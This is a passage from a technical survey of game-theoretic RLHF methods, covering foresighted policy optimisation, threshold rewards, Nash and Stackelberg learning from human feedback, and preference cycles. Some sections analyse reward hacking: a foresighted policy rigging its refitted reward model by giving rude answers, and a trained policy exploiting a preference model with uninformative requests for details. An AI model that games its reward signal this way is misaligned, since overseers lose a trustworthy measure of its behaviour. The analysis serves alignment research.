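Gauthier and colleagues work out what a leading policy should maximise. They begin with a simplified setting in which people rate single responses. Each response y has a true utility U(y), and the reward model learns from these numbers. Write θ for the policy's parameters and ν for the reward model's, and leave out the prompt. The leader maximises

F(θ) = J(θ, ν\*(θ)), where ν\*(θ) minimises L(θ, ν) = E[ ℓ(y; ν) ] + Ω(ν)

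J is the usual expected reward minus the KL penalty. The average in L is over the policy's own responses, ℓ(y; ν) = ½(r_ν(y) − U(y))² is the squared error, and Ω is a regularisation term. The chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

∇F = ∇_θ J + (dν\*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_ν J

The first part, ∇_θ J, is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The rest is the steering gradient, which accounts for the policy's effect on the refitted reward model.

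Implicit differentiation supplies dν\*/dθ, as it did for *PARL* with the levels reversed:

dν\*/dθ = − H⁻¹ · ∇²_νθ L

where H is the Hessian of the reward model's loss. The policy affects L only by changing how often each response appears. The log-derivative trick therefore turns the mixed derivative into an average over responses:

dν\*/dθ = E[ I(y) · (∇_θ ln π_θ(y))ᵀ ], with I(y) = − H⁻¹ ∇_ν ℓ(y; ν\*)

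I(y) is an influence function, a tool from robust statistics. It measures how fast the fitted parameters move when response y gets slightly more weight in the training data.

Only the reward part of J depends on ν, so ∇_ν J is the average of ∇_ν r_ν(y) over the policy's responses. Call this average ḡ. Then the steering gradient is

E[ (ḡ · I(y)) · ∇_θ ln π_θ(y) ]

This has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, with ḡ · I(y) where the reward would be. A leading policy therefore behaves like an ordinary one that trains on the effective reward

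r̃(y) = r_ν\*(y) + ḡ · I(y)

The added term is the rate at which the policy's average score would rise if the training data contained a little more of y.

For example, suppose the reward model has one parameter, c, and gives every response that score. If the policy chooses equally often between two responses with true utilities of 1 and 0, the best fit is c = 0.5. The ordinary gradient contains no information about which response is better. But giving the good response more weight would raise c at a rate of 0.5, and giving the bad one more weight would lower it at the same rate. Adding these effects to the score of 0.5 gives effective rewards of 1 and 0, which are the true utilities.

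The derivation also applies to comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues pair each response from the policy with one from the reference policy and average the influence over the second response. The influence of a pair is proportional to δ, the reward model's predicted probability that the first response wins minus the true probability. If the model predicts the true probability for every pair, the steering gradient is zero, apart from any effect of regularisation, as in the 80/20 example.

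Standard iterative RLHF omits the steering gradient, and Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can lead to "alignment collapse". A reward model's score is the true utility plus an error, and the ordinary gradient pushes the policy towards responses where either is high. Refitting the reward model may correct an overestimate, but by then the policy has moved to other responses that the model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues say that a policy trained with the steering gradient would correct itself, because it would discount responses that the reward model currently overrates.

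### Whether foresight improves alignment

The leader in this game maximises the score that the refitted reward model will give, and that objective doesn't include human utility. Better responses would raise the later score, but so would data that make the reward model give the same responses higher scores. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a response earns a bonus if producing it pushes the reward model towards overrating it. They say only that their formulation "suggests" better alignment, and they don't prove that the leader's solution has higher utility than the standard one.

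They do prove that the standard method can fail. In their example, a response is a vector, the reward model is linear, and the policy responds exactly to each new version of the model. Every update then multiplies the model's weights by a single number, so the response can only move along the line on which it started. Under their assumptions, it moves past the best point on that line and settles beyond it. The proof doesn't cover a policy with foresight.

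Two short calculations, neither of them from the paper, suggest that the answer depends on the kind of feedback. For numerical ratings the news is good. Suppose that the reward model includes an adjustable constant added to every score, with no regularisation on it. At the best fit, the average error on the policy's responses must be zero, because otherwise changing the constant would improve the fit. The average score after refitting therefore equals the average true utility, and

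F(θ) = E[ U(y) ] − the KL penalty

A policy that accounts for how the reward model will be refit then maximises exactly the right objective, however crude the rest of the reward model is. The argument requires accurate ratings and a complete refit of the reward model on the current policy's responses.

Comparisons can't determine that constant, and without it foresight can do harm. Suppose the policy can answer politely or rudely, and people compare each answer with the same standard answer. They prefer the polite answer 60% of the time and the rude one 5%. The reward model has one parameter, w, and the rewards are w for the polite answer, 0 for the standard answer and −w for the rude answer. This is wrong because it makes politeness help as much as rudeness hurts.

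If a share q of the policy's answers are rude, the best fit satisfies σ(w) = 0.6 + 0.35q. Rude answers lose nearly every comparison, so fitting the model to these comparisons raises the reward it assigns to politeness. The table gives the effective rewards for a policy that is almost always polite.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to the standard answer | Fitted reward | Steering term | Effective reward |
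|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 60% | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Rude | 5% | −0.41 | 1.46 | 1.05 |

An ordinary policy with no KL penalty would always be polite. A policy with foresight would be rude about 12% of the time, which raises its average score after refitting from 0.405 to 0.444. But the share of people who prefer its answers to the standard one falls from 60% to 53%. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy doesn't remove the incentive. The ordinary policy is then rude 0.03% of the time, and the policy with foresight is rude 15% of the time.

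Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg analysed this risk in general in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). They call a learning process riggable if an agent can steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, and uninfluenceable if it only learns facts about the environment. They show that an uninfluenceable process can't be rigged, and that an agent with a riggable process may choose actions that are worse under every reward function the process could learn. The rude answers are an example, because every value of w that the model could learn is positive and so scores them below the polite ones.

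By this standard, reward fitting is safe when the data are unlimited and cover every pair, the Bradley–Terry model is true and the reward class is correct, because the fitted reward then doesn't depend on the policy. When the reward class is wrong, the learning process can become riggable even if people's preferences never change. Unfortunately, Gauthier and colleagues expect foresight to be most useful in this same case.

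### The correction used in practice

Their proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's objective with a weight γ. The exact term needs the inverse Hessian of the reward model's loss, which is too expensive for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues therefore replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, ḡ with the gradient of the response's own reward, and the best-fitting reward model with the current one. For ratings, the result is

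− ( r(y) − U(y) ) · ‖∇_ν r(y)‖²

This lowers the score of a response that the reward model overrates and raises the score of one that it underrates. But to compute it, the developer has to know the true utility U(y), and a developer who knew that would not need RLHF. The paper calls a source of this information an oracle.

A second version avoids the oracle by comparing the last two reward models. For ratings, it uses r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y), the latest change in the response's score. If the latest refit lowered the score, the model was probably overrating the response and may still be.

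Replacing ḡ changes the correction substantially. The exact term counts a response's effect on the scores of everything the policy produces, while the approximation counts only the effect on that response's own score. In the politeness example, the exact term gives the rude answer a bonus of 1.46, but the approximation gives it a penalty of 0.35 (times γ). The approximation removes the part of the foresight that creates an incentive to manipulate the reward model. What remains is closer to ordinary error correction, so good results with FPO are weak evidence for the full Stackelberg objective.

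Gauthier and colleagues checked part of the approximation in a simulation. The corrections computed with and without the inverse Hessian pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means identical directions). However, the policy in that simulation put nearly all its probability on one response at a time, so ḡ and that response's own gradient would have been nearly equal anyway. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which was false at all 81 points in training where they tested it.

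### The experiments

In the main simulation, a response is a point in ten dimensions, and the true utility function is a sharp peak with a height of 10. The reward model is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50 samples. Over 4,000 rounds of training, standard RLHF first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while FPO with the oracle ended close to it. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave similar results.

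Simpler remedies also worked. Widening both hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Standard RLHF approached the peak when the reward model kept training on all past samples, but keeping only the last 500 was not reliably enough. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that combining comparisons from every round reduces over-optimisation. Developers already have reasons to use large reward models and keep old data, so the collapse may be less of a danger in practice than in this simulation.

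The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each of 500 prompts, the policy generated eight short responses and then trained on the one with the best score. Standard RLHF used the reward model's score alone, while FPO added one of the two corrections. Only the last layer of the reward model was trainable. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

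| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the oracle against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO without the oracle against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the oracle against FPO without it | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

A developer could use only the version without the oracle, and its advantage is small. The paper reports a one-sided p-value of 0.029, which would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test. Each result comes from a single random seed, so the tests measure variation between questions but not between training runs. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were about 49% for all three models.

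The larger gain is hard to interpret because the oracle is a frozen copy of the same Llama model, and its "utility" for a response is based on the probability it assigns to the text. Truth and helpfulness affect this utility only to the extent that they make text more probable. Correcting towards this oracle favours text that is typical of the starting model, much as a stronger KL penalty would. The comparisons don't include the starting model, so they can't show whether FPO improved on it or just did less damage than standard training.

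The judge's instructions to penalize confident false statements may also have helped the oracle version, since some of its sample answers are refusals. When asked to complete the name of a Gulf state that begins with "United", the standard RLHF model correctly answered the United Arab Emirates, while the model trained using FPO with the oracle replied that it had no information.

The theory makes the policy the leader by assuming that the reward model trains almost to convergence between policy updates. Neither experiment used this schedule. In the simulation, the policy took 15 steps in each round before the reward model's update. In the language-model experiment, both models took one step after every four prompts.

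### A reward that differs from the true one

Wang and colleagues make the reward provider the leader again, but with a better objective than predicting comparisons. The leader maximises the average of the user's utility, r_U, and can give the policy any reward r that helps achieve this. In practice, r_U is itself a reward model fitted to preferences, which they treat as the user's true utility. The follower is the KL-penalised policy for r. With this objective, the leader would make rewards as extreme as possible, so they require every reward to lie between 0 and a limit B.

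The paper's opening example is a political prompt to which the starting model gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The left-leaning answer has a utility of 1 to the user, and the neutral answer has a utility of 2. With β = 1, training on these utilities as rewards raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%, for an average utility of 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises the share to 69% and the average utility to 1.69.

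The general theorem is that the best reward has a threshold. Each response with a utility above m gets B and each one below m gets 0, where m is the average utility of the policy that results. The reason is visible in the derivative of the average utility with respect to the reward for one response:

(1/β) · π(y) · ( r_U(y) − average utility )

Raising the reward for y shifts probability to y from all the other responses, which helps if y is better than average and hurts if it is worse. So the provider should push every reward to one end of the allowed range.

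Wang and colleagues find m for a prompt by sampling responses from the starting model, scoring them, and searching for the value that satisfies the condition. A hard threshold is sensitive to small errors, so in practice they use the smooth version B · σ(α(r_U(y) − m)), where α sets the steepness.

The theorem holds β fixed and leaves the KL penalty out of the leader's objective, so it doesn't mean that the true reward is the wrong thing to train on. A calculation that isn't in the paper shows the effect of these choices. It uses three responses with utilities of 1, 2 and 3, which the starting model gives equally often, and sets B = 3.

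| Rewards | β | Average utility | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2.58 | 0.27 |
| Threshold: 0, 0, 3 | 1 | 2.86 | 0.73 |
| True: 1, 2, 3 | 0.48 | 2.86 | 0.68 |

Lowering β with the true reward gives the same utility as the threshold reward and stays closer to the starting model. This holds in general because the KL-penalised policy for the true reward has the highest average utility of any policy with the same divergence. A single β with the true reward is also the most efficient choice when utility and divergence are both averaged over prompts, even though, as Wang and colleagues stress, their threshold adapts to each prompt and a change in β does not.

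The threshold reward is optimal under a different limit, one on how much the policy can change the relative probability of two responses. Rewards between 0 and B can change it by a factor of at most e^(B/β), and no policy within that limit has a higher average utility than the one the threshold reward produces. A developer might want this limit because the fitted r_U can be badly wrong about unusual responses, and a cap prevents one huge score from dominating the policy.

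Wang and colleagues tested the method on inference-time alignment, in which a reward model steers a fixed language model as it generates text. They used two eight-billion-parameter models, two preference datasets and two existing steering methods, ARGS and controlled decoding. They tuned the reward strength, 1/β, for the unmodified methods and then kept it for the others, so the gains don't come simply from comparison with a poorly chosen β.

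| Model and dataset | Steering method | Average reward, starting model | With unmodified reward | With threshold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | Controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP | ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP | Controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP | ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

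The gains are consistent but mostly small. Wang and colleagues left out controlled decoding for Llama because it didn't improve on the starting model even with the unmodified reward. They also tried using the average score of the sampled responses as the threshold. On SHP with Qwen, this gave 3.30 with ARGS and 3.18 with controlled decoding, so choosing the threshold by the theorem seems to help.

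In these tests, the same reward model guided the text generation and scored the results, so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the answers. On average, GPT-4 rated the new method's answers as good as or better than those of the unmodified methods in 66.8% of comparisons. This figure counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50%, and 66.8% overstates the new method's advantage.

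## Games between policies, without a reward model

The games between a policy and a reward model change which of the two is optimized in anticipation of the other. The reward model still gives each response a single number, so it can't reproduce a cycle like the one in the three-group population, where 65% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A.

Replacing the logistic curve with a different one doesn't help. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that, if there are no exact ties, a reward function can rank every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Some three responses in any longer cycle form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough.

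Instead of learning a reward, the developer can work directly with the preference function by training a model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first to the second. For a prompt with eight responses, a preference function has 28 probabilities to learn, one for each pair, while a reward function has only seven differences. The preference function can therefore reproduce any pattern of preferences between pairs. But it doesn't determine what the policy should answer, because when preferences form a cycle, every response in the cycle loses to another.

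### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define the best policy through a game. Write P(π ≻ π') for the probability that a person prefers a response from policy π to one from policy π', averaged over prompts and responses. They look for

π\* = the policy that maximises, over π, the minimum over π' of P(π ≻ π')

Each policy's score is its win rate against its strongest opponent. Two players each choose a policy, and their win rates add up to one, so von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium. The players' roles are interchangeable, so the equilibrium win rate is ½, and no policy can beat the equilibrium policy π\* more than half the time. The opponent only represents the alternatives to π\* and is not deployed.

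In practice the game includes KL penalties for both players:

P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

This game has exactly one equilibrium. Suppose π₁ and π₂ are both equilibrium policies. In a constant-sum game, equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, so both are best responses to π₂. But the penalty makes the payoff strictly concave in a player's own policy, so π₂ has only one best response, and therefore π₁ = π₂.

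The penalty also weakens the guarantee. A rival π' can now beat π\* with probability up to

½ + β · [ KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) ]

so a rival can win more than half the time only by departing further from the reference policy than π\* does.

The equilibrium satisfies

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π\*)/β )

where P(y ≻ π\*) is the win rate of response y against π\*. This is the RLHF formula with a win rate in place of the reward, but π\* appears on both sides, so an algorithm has to search for it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always.

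In the 80/20 example, response a's win rate against any opponent is 0.3 higher than b's. With a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium policy therefore produces response a 57% of the time when β = 1 and 95% when β = 0.1, compared with 80% and over 99.99% under RLHF. The same β has a stronger effect here because win rates lie between 0 and 1, whereas rewards can be any size.

The two objectives can disagree even when the Bradley–Terry model is true. Munos and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2 for three responses, and a policy that must give the first response twice as often as the second. Average reward is highest, at 0.73, if the policy never gives the third response. A policy that always gives the third response has an average reward of 0.69, but people prefer its responses to those of the reward-maximising policy in 50 of 99 comparisons. A strong KL penalty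 can restrict a policy in a similar way.

### How the algorithms approach the equilibrium

In the simplest form of self-play, each update raises the probability of responses that beat the current policy. These updates can cycle, as refitting the reward model did for the three-group population. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) cites results showing that under multiplicative weights, a standard update rule of this kind, the average of all the policies approaches equilibrium while the latest policy moves away from it. To use the average, a developer would have to store many copies of a large model.

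Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by making the opponent a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. With step size η, each round has two steps:

1. Form the mixture π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Set the new policy to π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π_mix) ).

"MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of methods in which each step balances improvement against distance from the current point. Munos and colleagues prove that after each round, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 1 − ηβ times its previous value, plus 2η². If the step size η shrinks at the right rate, the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound reaches 0.01 after about 800 rounds with β = 1 and about 80,000 with β = 0.1.

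The theorem assumes exact preferences and a policy with a separate probability for every response. For language models, Munos and colleagues use policy gradients and mix the two models one token at a time, which isn't quite the same as mixing whole responses. They tested this on text summarisation, with PaLM 2 Large as judge. The best version gave the reference policy a weight of 0.125 in the opponent. It beat every other model they trained, winning 59.2% of comparisons against pure self-play and 59.8% against an RLHF baseline. They warn that the RLHF comparison isn't a fair test, because the methods relied on different learned models, and they didn't tune each algorithm's settings.

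Many self-play algorithms followed. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups them by whether the game they solve includes KL penalties. SPO (2024), one of the methods for the game without penalties, keeps regret low. Regret here is how much better the best single policy would have done against the same sequence of opponents. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a version of regret that includes the KL penalties.

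Recent theory has focused on the latest policy, since that is the one a developer would deploy. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves linear convergence without any KL penalty, so after an initial period the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. The algorithm is an optimistic form of multiplicative weights, which extrapolates from the last change in the opponent's play. The proof also relaxes an earlier requirement that the equilibrium be unique. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives a high-probability guarantee for the latest policy when the policy has parameters instead of a table of probabilities, which is closer to practice. According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, guarantees are still missing for games with more than two players when the players use different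 preference functions, because the payoffs then no longer add up to a constant.

### Stackelberg learning from human feedback

Pásztor and colleagues let the two policies answer in turn. A leader π answers the prompt with y. A follower ω sees both the prompt and y, and gives a response y' that people should prefer. The leader maximises and the follower minimises

E[ p(y ≻ y') + β_F · KL( ω(· | y) ‖ ω_ref(· | y) ) ] − β_L · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

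In a standard Stackelberg game, the follower observes only the leader's strategy, which may be random. Here the follower observes the leader's actual response, so the leader gains nothing by randomising. Without KL penalties, there is always a solution in which both players are deterministic.

With positive penalty weights, and reference policies that give every response some probability, the solution is unique. The proof is easier than for the Nash game, because for any given y the follower has an ordinary RLHF problem in which the reward is p(y' ≻ y):

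ω\*(y' | y) ∝ ω_ref(y' | y) · exp( p(y' ≻ y)/β_F )

This doesn't depend on how often the leader gives y. Each of the leader's responses therefore has a fixed score,

s(y) = −β_F · ln Σ_y' ω_ref(y' | y) · exp( −p(y ≻ y')/β_F )

and the leader's best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/β_L). The proof in the paper leaves the follower's KL term out of this score. That makes its formula for the leader inexact but doesn't affect uniqueness.

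So each response again gets a single number, a softened version of its win rate against the reply most likely to beat it. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, this number doesn't depend on which pairs are common in the data. In principle, a developer could solve the game in two passes, training the follower first and then the leader.

Pásztor and colleagues instead train the leader and follower at the same time with an algorithm named StackelbergGDA. It takes larger steps for the follower, so that the follower stays close to its best reply while the leader changes slowly. For policies with a separate probability for every response, the average policy comes within ε of equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε² steps, but the latest policy has no such guarantee. In the language-model version, a single network plays both roles, and the follower's prompt contains the leader's answer and an instruction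 to improve it. The loss printed for this version gives the follower's penalty the wrong sign, which would encourage the follower to depart from the reference policy. This may be a misprint, and the penalty weight in the main experiments was only 0.001.

Those experiments used HelpSteer2, a dataset of 11,826 dialogues that people had rated on five attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. Pásztor and colleagues fitted a reward model to each attribute and treated the five models as voters. They used the resulting preference function both to train the policies and to evaluate them.

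| Starting model (Qwen2.5) | Nash-MD against starting model | Leader against starting model | Follower against starting model | Leader against Nash-MD | Follower against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 72.1% | 73.4% | 80.0% | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 79.1% | 70.7% | 81.3% | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| 3 billion | 80.1% | 68.1% | 82.1% | 36.2% | 49.3% |

With the smallest model, the leader matched Nash-MD and the follower beat it. At the two larger sizes, the leader clearly lost to Nash-MD, and the follower, which needs two generations, only matched a single answer from Nash-MD. Pásztor and colleagues say the leader might improve with a different balance between the two roles.

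Training a model to revise answers seems useful. In the 0.5-billion-parameter experiment, the follower's revisions beat Nash-MD's original answers 60% of the time, while Nash-MD's own revisions beat them 49% of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from the Tülu 3 project, with a 70-billion-parameter model as judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate was 8.8% for the starting model, 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. A DPO model trained from the same starting point scored 33.4%. Without the length correction, the DPO model beat the follower, 40.2% to 34.5%. On IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, the starting model scored 67.5%, the leader 71.7% and the follower 61.9%. These results don't show whether the sequential game helped at this size, because the DPO model learned from different feedback and there was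 no Nash-MD or RLHF run with the same judge.

### Three answers for three groups

Without KL penalties, the three-group population can be solved by hand under each concept. In the Nash equilibrium, every response must win half its comparisons with the policy, since otherwise an opponent could beat the policy by always giving a response that wins more than half. Let a, b and c be the policy's probabilities of answering A, B and C. A's win rate is 0.5a + 0.65b + 0.4c, which equals 0.5 when 0.15b = 0.10c. The same condition for B gives 0.15a = 0.25c. So a : b : c = 5 : 2 : 3, and the policy answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

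The Stackelberg leader chooses the response that wins most often against its strongest reply. A wins 40% of the time against C, B wins 35% against A, and C wins 25% against B, so the leader always answers A. In this population, the only people who prefer a response to its strongest reply are those who rank it first, so the leader picks the most popular first choice.

As before, a reward model fitted to all pairs equally picks B.

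| Method | Answer | Average win rate against A, B and C | Lowest win rate against any of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Stackelberg leader | A | 51.7% | 40% |
| Reward fitted to all pairs equally | B | 53.3% | 35% |

B is the best choice if the alternative is equally likely to be any of the three. The Nash policy is safest if a competitor may choose the alternative after studying it. A suits a developer who wants one consistent answer and expects someone to look for a better one.

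The Nash policy also changes gradually as the population changes. If two people in every hundred move from the second group to the first, the reward model's choice switches from B to A, while the Nash probabilities change by at most four percentage points. The Stackelberg leader still answers A, but it too would switch abruptly if the second group became the largest.

The follower is most useful when people can ask again. Starting from A, it offers C and then B, so 40% of people have seen their favourite after one answer, 65% after two and 100% after three. With independent draws from the Nash policy, the figures are about 35%, 55% and 69%. A policy that always answers B stays at 35%. But much of the follower's advantage comes from not repeating itself, which a developer could also achieve by asking for a different answer.

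### Randomness, cost and the preference model

Random answers are awkward when users need consistency. For example, two people with the same medical question shouldn't get contradictory advice because the population's preferences form a cycle. Liu and colleagues see a benefit in the randomness because it keeps the policy from collapsing to a single response. They prove that, without ties or KL penalties, the Nash policy gives one response every time if and only if a majority prefers that response to each alternative.

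But this theorem also limits what the method does for minorities. If 51% of people prefer A to everything else, the Nash policy always answers A and never gives the other 49% their first choice. Even when preferences form a cycle, the probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups. In the three-group population, the policy answers B only 20% of the time, though it is the first choice of 35%, and C 30% of the time, though it is the first choice of 25%.

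These methods require moderately more computation. Nash-MD runs two models to generate the opponent's response. StackelbergGDA generates two responses per prompt and gives the follower a longer prompt. Pásztor and colleagues consider the computation this takes comparable to that of other online methods. Using the follower after training requires generating a second answer.

A more serious problem is that the preference model is a fitted approximation, and a policy can exploit it just as it can exploit a reward model. The equilibrium guarantee covers only the preferences that the model has learned. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, the individual attribute models were right on only 59% to 78% of validation comparisons. One StackelbergGDA run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of about 85% by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details, because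 the preference function favoured brevity and simplicity.

### Whether the games model the feedback loop

Munos and colleagues argue that the preference function avoids the problem of policy-dependent data because it stays the same whichever policy produced the comparisons, while a misspecified reward does not. In repeated rounds, they argue, developers could keep the preference model and add new comparisons to it, but would have to relearn a reward model.

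With unlimited data on every pair and a flexible enough model, the loop would therefore make no difference. Neither game contains such a loop, since the second player is another policy, not a dataset that changes in response to training. The games supply a target, a more general model of the human and a solution concept, but they take the preference function as given. With finite data, the policy still determines which pairs people compare, and so where the preference model is accurate. Munos and colleagues acknowledge this and give it as one reason for the KL penalty.

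The Nash equilibrium is still closely related to iterative RLHF. Munos and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pairs from a policy reproduces each response's average win rate against that policy. At a stable point of the loop, the policy is also optimal for the reward, so with a uniform reference policy the reward gap between two responses is β times the log of their probability ratio. If β shrinks towards zero and every response keeps some probability, the reward gaps also shrink to zero, and the reward model predicts even odds for every pair. Because the fitted reward matches the average win rates, each response must then win half its comparisons with the policy, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium.

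In the three-group population, the stable policy at β = 0.1 is A 51%, B 23% and C 26%, but refitting never reached it. At β = 0.01 the stable policy is about 50%, 20% and 30%. Nash-MD is guaranteed to converge in its own KL-penalised game, whose equilibrium approaches the same 50/20/30 split as β shrinks. So in this example, Nash learning is a reliable way to approach the stable policy that iterative RLHF can't reach.

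### How often preferences form cycles

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are almost inevitable, which matters because most of this machinery is unnecessary if cycles are rare. In their model, each labeller ranks n responses at random, with better responses more likely to be ranked near the top, and the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as n grows.

However, the cycles in this theorem come from having a fixed number of labellers. The model gives each response a positive weight λ, and a newly drawn labeller prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of ln λ, so a reward model could describe the whole population exactly, even though the majority votes of any small panel would contain cycles. Liu and colleagues report that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses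 produce a cycle, but nobody knows how real populations divide.

The largest experimental count has a similar weakness. Pásztor and colleagues compared 20 responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and found at least one cycle for 57% of prompts. Votes from their five attribute models decided each comparison, so the figure reflects both real conflicts between attributes and errors in the models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) build cycles deliberately. Both take responses with several ratings from the UltraFeedback dataset and change the criterion from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness. This tests whether a preference model can learn a cycle, but doesn't measure how common cycles are.

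Automated judges can also be inconsistent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests Llama 3 models for cycles and varies the order of the responses to reduce position bias. Munos and colleagues' results also contain a cycle, although they don't discuss it. With PaLM 2 as the judge, RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat an average of past policies, and that average beat RLHF. Each won only about 51% of the time, so the cycle could easily be noise.

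*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) concludes that most observed cycles are noise, because removing them improved results in response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. This is reasonable evidence about those datasets, but ranking models in a single order already assumes that cycles don't matter. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights comparisons whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model, then fits a Bradley–Terry model. The full curation method raised agreement with human judgements, but this step would also remove a real cycle like the one in the three-group population.

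Individual annotators are also often inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds large inconsistencies in how typical annotators score similar prompts in the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets. This makes real cycles harder to detect, though it doesn't by itself produce a cycle. Distinguishing a 60% majority from an even split at two standard errors takes roughly 100 independent votes, so checking every pair among 20 responses would take about 19,000 votes for a single prompt.

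## What counts as success when people disagree or misreport

The formulations based on games between policies take a preference function as given. *PARL* similarly treats each human answer as a draw from an unknown distribution and doesn't explain where that distribution comes from. Neither approach specifies what a developer should aim for when people disagree, or what happens if people answer dishonestly.

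### Three possible targets

A developer could try to maximise people's average reward, reproduce the split in their preferences, or follow a voting rule such as majority rule. These targets can conflict even when there are only two responses, a and b. Suppose everyone rates both from 0 to 1. 80% of people slightly prefer a, rating it 0.6 and b 0.5. The other 20% rate a at 0 and b at 1.

| Target | Policy | Average rating | Users who get the response they prefer |
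|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average rating | Always b | 0.60 | 20% |
| Reproduce the split | a 80%, b 20% | 0.50 | 68% |
| Majority rule | Always a | 0.48 | 80% |

If the minority instead rated b at 0.6 and a at 0.5, a would have the higher average, but people who always choose their favourite would make the same comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that random choice doesn't remove the problem. Unless choice probabilities rise in a straight line with the difference in reward, two populations can produce identical data but differ in which response has the higher average. The statistical guarantees for RLHF assume that everyone shares one reward function, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

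Standard RLHF doesn't reliably hit any of these targets. Even with a uniform reference policy, it reproduces the 80/20 split only at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it produces b about 6% of the time, although 20% of people prefer b.

### Preference collapse and the matching regulariser

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should reproduce the split in people's preferences. Their example is a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, which needs to know whether its customers divide 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. This is a good reason to want a model that can state these percentages, but a weaker reason to have it answer each user at random in those proportions. In the table, random answers give fewer people the response they prefer than majority rule does.

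Xiao and colleagues mainly object that the KL penalty passes on the reference policy's bias even when the reward model is perfect. If the reference policy almost never gives a response, the trained policy almost never gives it either. They call the extreme case preference collapse. When they sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability shrinks with every extra token.

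Their remedy is a different regulariser, R, which they derive from the target. They want the policy that maximises

Σ_y π(y) · [ r(y) + R(π(y)) ]

to give each response with probability proportional to exp r(y). At the maximum, since probabilities must sum to one,

r(y) + R(π(y)) + π(y) · R′(π(y)) = constant

The target policy satisfies r(y) = ln π(y) + constant, and substituting this gives

R(π) + π · R′(π) = − ln π + constant

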